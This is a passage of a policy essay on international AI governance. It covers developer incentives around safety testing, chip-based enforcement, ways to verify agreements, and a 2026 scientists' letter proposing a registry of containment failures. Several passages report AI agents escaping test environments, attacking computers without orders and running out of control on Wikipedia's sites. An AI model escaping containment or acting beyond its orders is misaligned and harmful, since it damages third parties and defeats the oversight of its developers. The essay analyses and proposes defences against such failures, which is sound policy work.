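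Suppose a developer gains 2 units from a pass and loses 10 from a public failure followed by a ban. It will volunteer for testing only if it thinks its chance of failing is below one in six, so the tester will mostly see models that developers already think are safe. If a first failure led only to a private warning and time for repairs, a loss of 1 unit, the developer would volunteer whenever it thought its chance of failing was below two in three. Mild early consequences would therefore bring in more of the models that need testing. The consequences would have to be harsher for a developer that failed the retest, or developers would have little reason to make the repairs.

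Suppose the American model had failed. Washington has the power to delay a launch, but Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes it doubtful that he would delay one because a Swiss body had found a fault. He might delay the launch quietly and give another reason.

Compliance also depends on what is being tested. A model that attacks computers without orders endangers its owner, so both governments have a reason to want it fixed. But if a model fails because it is too good at hacking when asked, its government may see it as a useful weapon. In June, Washington responded to Mythos 5 by letting selected American organisations use it before foreigners could. A neutral body would therefore do better to begin with tests of unwanted behaviour and leave tests of dangerous capabilities for later, although those capabilities may be what frightens the other government most.

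### An IAEA for AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers a way to put power behind an international body. Most regulation would be national. Developers would notify their national regulator before training any model with more than a set amount of computation, and independent bodies such as the safety institutes would test the model before release. An International AI Agency, growing out of the Network, would align the national rules and monitor them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

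Chips are attractive as a means of enforcing compliance because they are physical, expensive and hard to do without. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries restrict nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

One objection is that the plan has lost part of its basis. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield could reply that building such institutions takes years or decades, as he says himself, and that the EU and several American states have continued without the federal government.

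A more serious objection is that the agency would depend on one of the rivals for its power. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain, and American policy on chips changes quickly. Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule* reports that in May 2025 the Trump administration revoked a four-month-old rule that had limited chip sales to most of the world. An agency that relied on such rules could lose its leverage suddenly. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to build frontier models together, and puts agreements with adversaries last. China would still have one strong reason to join, because certification could restore its access to chips that Washington now denies it, but Washington would then have to give up an advantage it has worked hard to keep.

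The plan also assumes that AI progress will keep depending on enormous computing power. Belfield admits the plan becomes much less compelling if developers find far more efficient methods or can spread training across many small sites.

Far more countries can offer access to markets than access to chips, so market access might suit a neutral leader better. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes an international body that would audit national safety rules, with market access conditional on compliance. A scientists' statement described by Fortune (2024) similarly starts with national authorities and adds a new international body in the long term. Neither proposal would stop a home state from keeping an unreleased model within its borders.

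### Verifying an agreement

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how one government could check whether another is keeping its promises about AI. They cover three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't running a large training job, and confirming that an evaluation used the right model.

For the last task, they suggest running the test inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved and would hide each side's secrets from the other. Inspectors could compare the weights and code there with those in the public product to tell whether the developer had swapped the model. However, current chips may not withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

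Physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately, if governments let them in. They could check what the chips were doing by repeating a sample of the declared work in another data centre that both governments trusted. Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be hard to set up. A neutral country is an obvious host, but the guards and the hardware would matter more than the location.

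Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many agreements is probably feasible, but that most of the methods need years of research first. A critic could say that they assume away the main problem, since they assume governments strongly want an agreement and leave out enforcement. Scher and Thiergart reply in part that good verification can make agreements more likely, as it has in the past, and that the slow research has to begin before anyone signs. Switzerland or Singapore could pay for some of that research now without either rival's permission.

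Governments would also need to agree on what to verify. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and others called for binding international "red lines" by the end of 2026, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but governments are not close to such an agreement. Jackson (2025) observed in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* that AI companies are generally reluctant to accept binding rules.

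### The scientists' letter of October 2026

The most recent major proposal, an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, is less demanding. About 400 scientists published it on 13 October 2026. The number of signatories later rose to almost 500, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026). The signatories were responding to the attack on Hugging Face and other cases in which models had got out of their test environments.

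dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. Organisations should at first keep such models off outside networks altogether, which engineers call "air gapping". An international body should standardise safer ways of giving the models outside access, and keep a record of containment failures. Developers should have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually make them public. The body would not test models, so it would need much less access than the joint exercises do.

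Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree, calling the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. A registry would be worthwhile even for engineering failures, since engineers learn a great deal from investigating air crashes, which pose no existential risk.

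Virkkunen told Reuters a few days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. In November she conceded that the Commission didn't have a complete picture of the incidents and sometimes learned of them from the press, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Act may give her all the authority she needs, but her authority over companies in Europe hasn't kept her fully informed. An international registry might help her, but only if developers outside Europe reported to it.

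Making companies report is the hard part. The letter gives the proposed body no legal power over any company, as Arab48 (2026) points out, and the Trump administration opposes binding rules that might slow innovation. The administration has moved a little, however, as its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to Rozen in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. If the US and Chinese governments both collected such reports, a neutral registry could ask each for an agreed part of them.

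Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, argues that countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* reports that he compares the proposal to air-accident investigation. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the plane may take part. Governments with bad relations can cooperate on these investigations because their purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame.

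The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an escaped agent is easier to hide than a crashed airliner. Virkkunen said companies sometimes don't seem to know what their agents are doing. A registry that relied on developers would miss those cases, as well as any that developers chose not to report. Taking reports from victims too could reduce the problem. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said it had detected out-of-control OpenAI agents on its sites, though it found no sign of a breach, Infobae reports. A neutral country could collect such reports without a frontier model or permission from Washington or Beijing. But victims can report only what they notice, usually after the agent has escaped.
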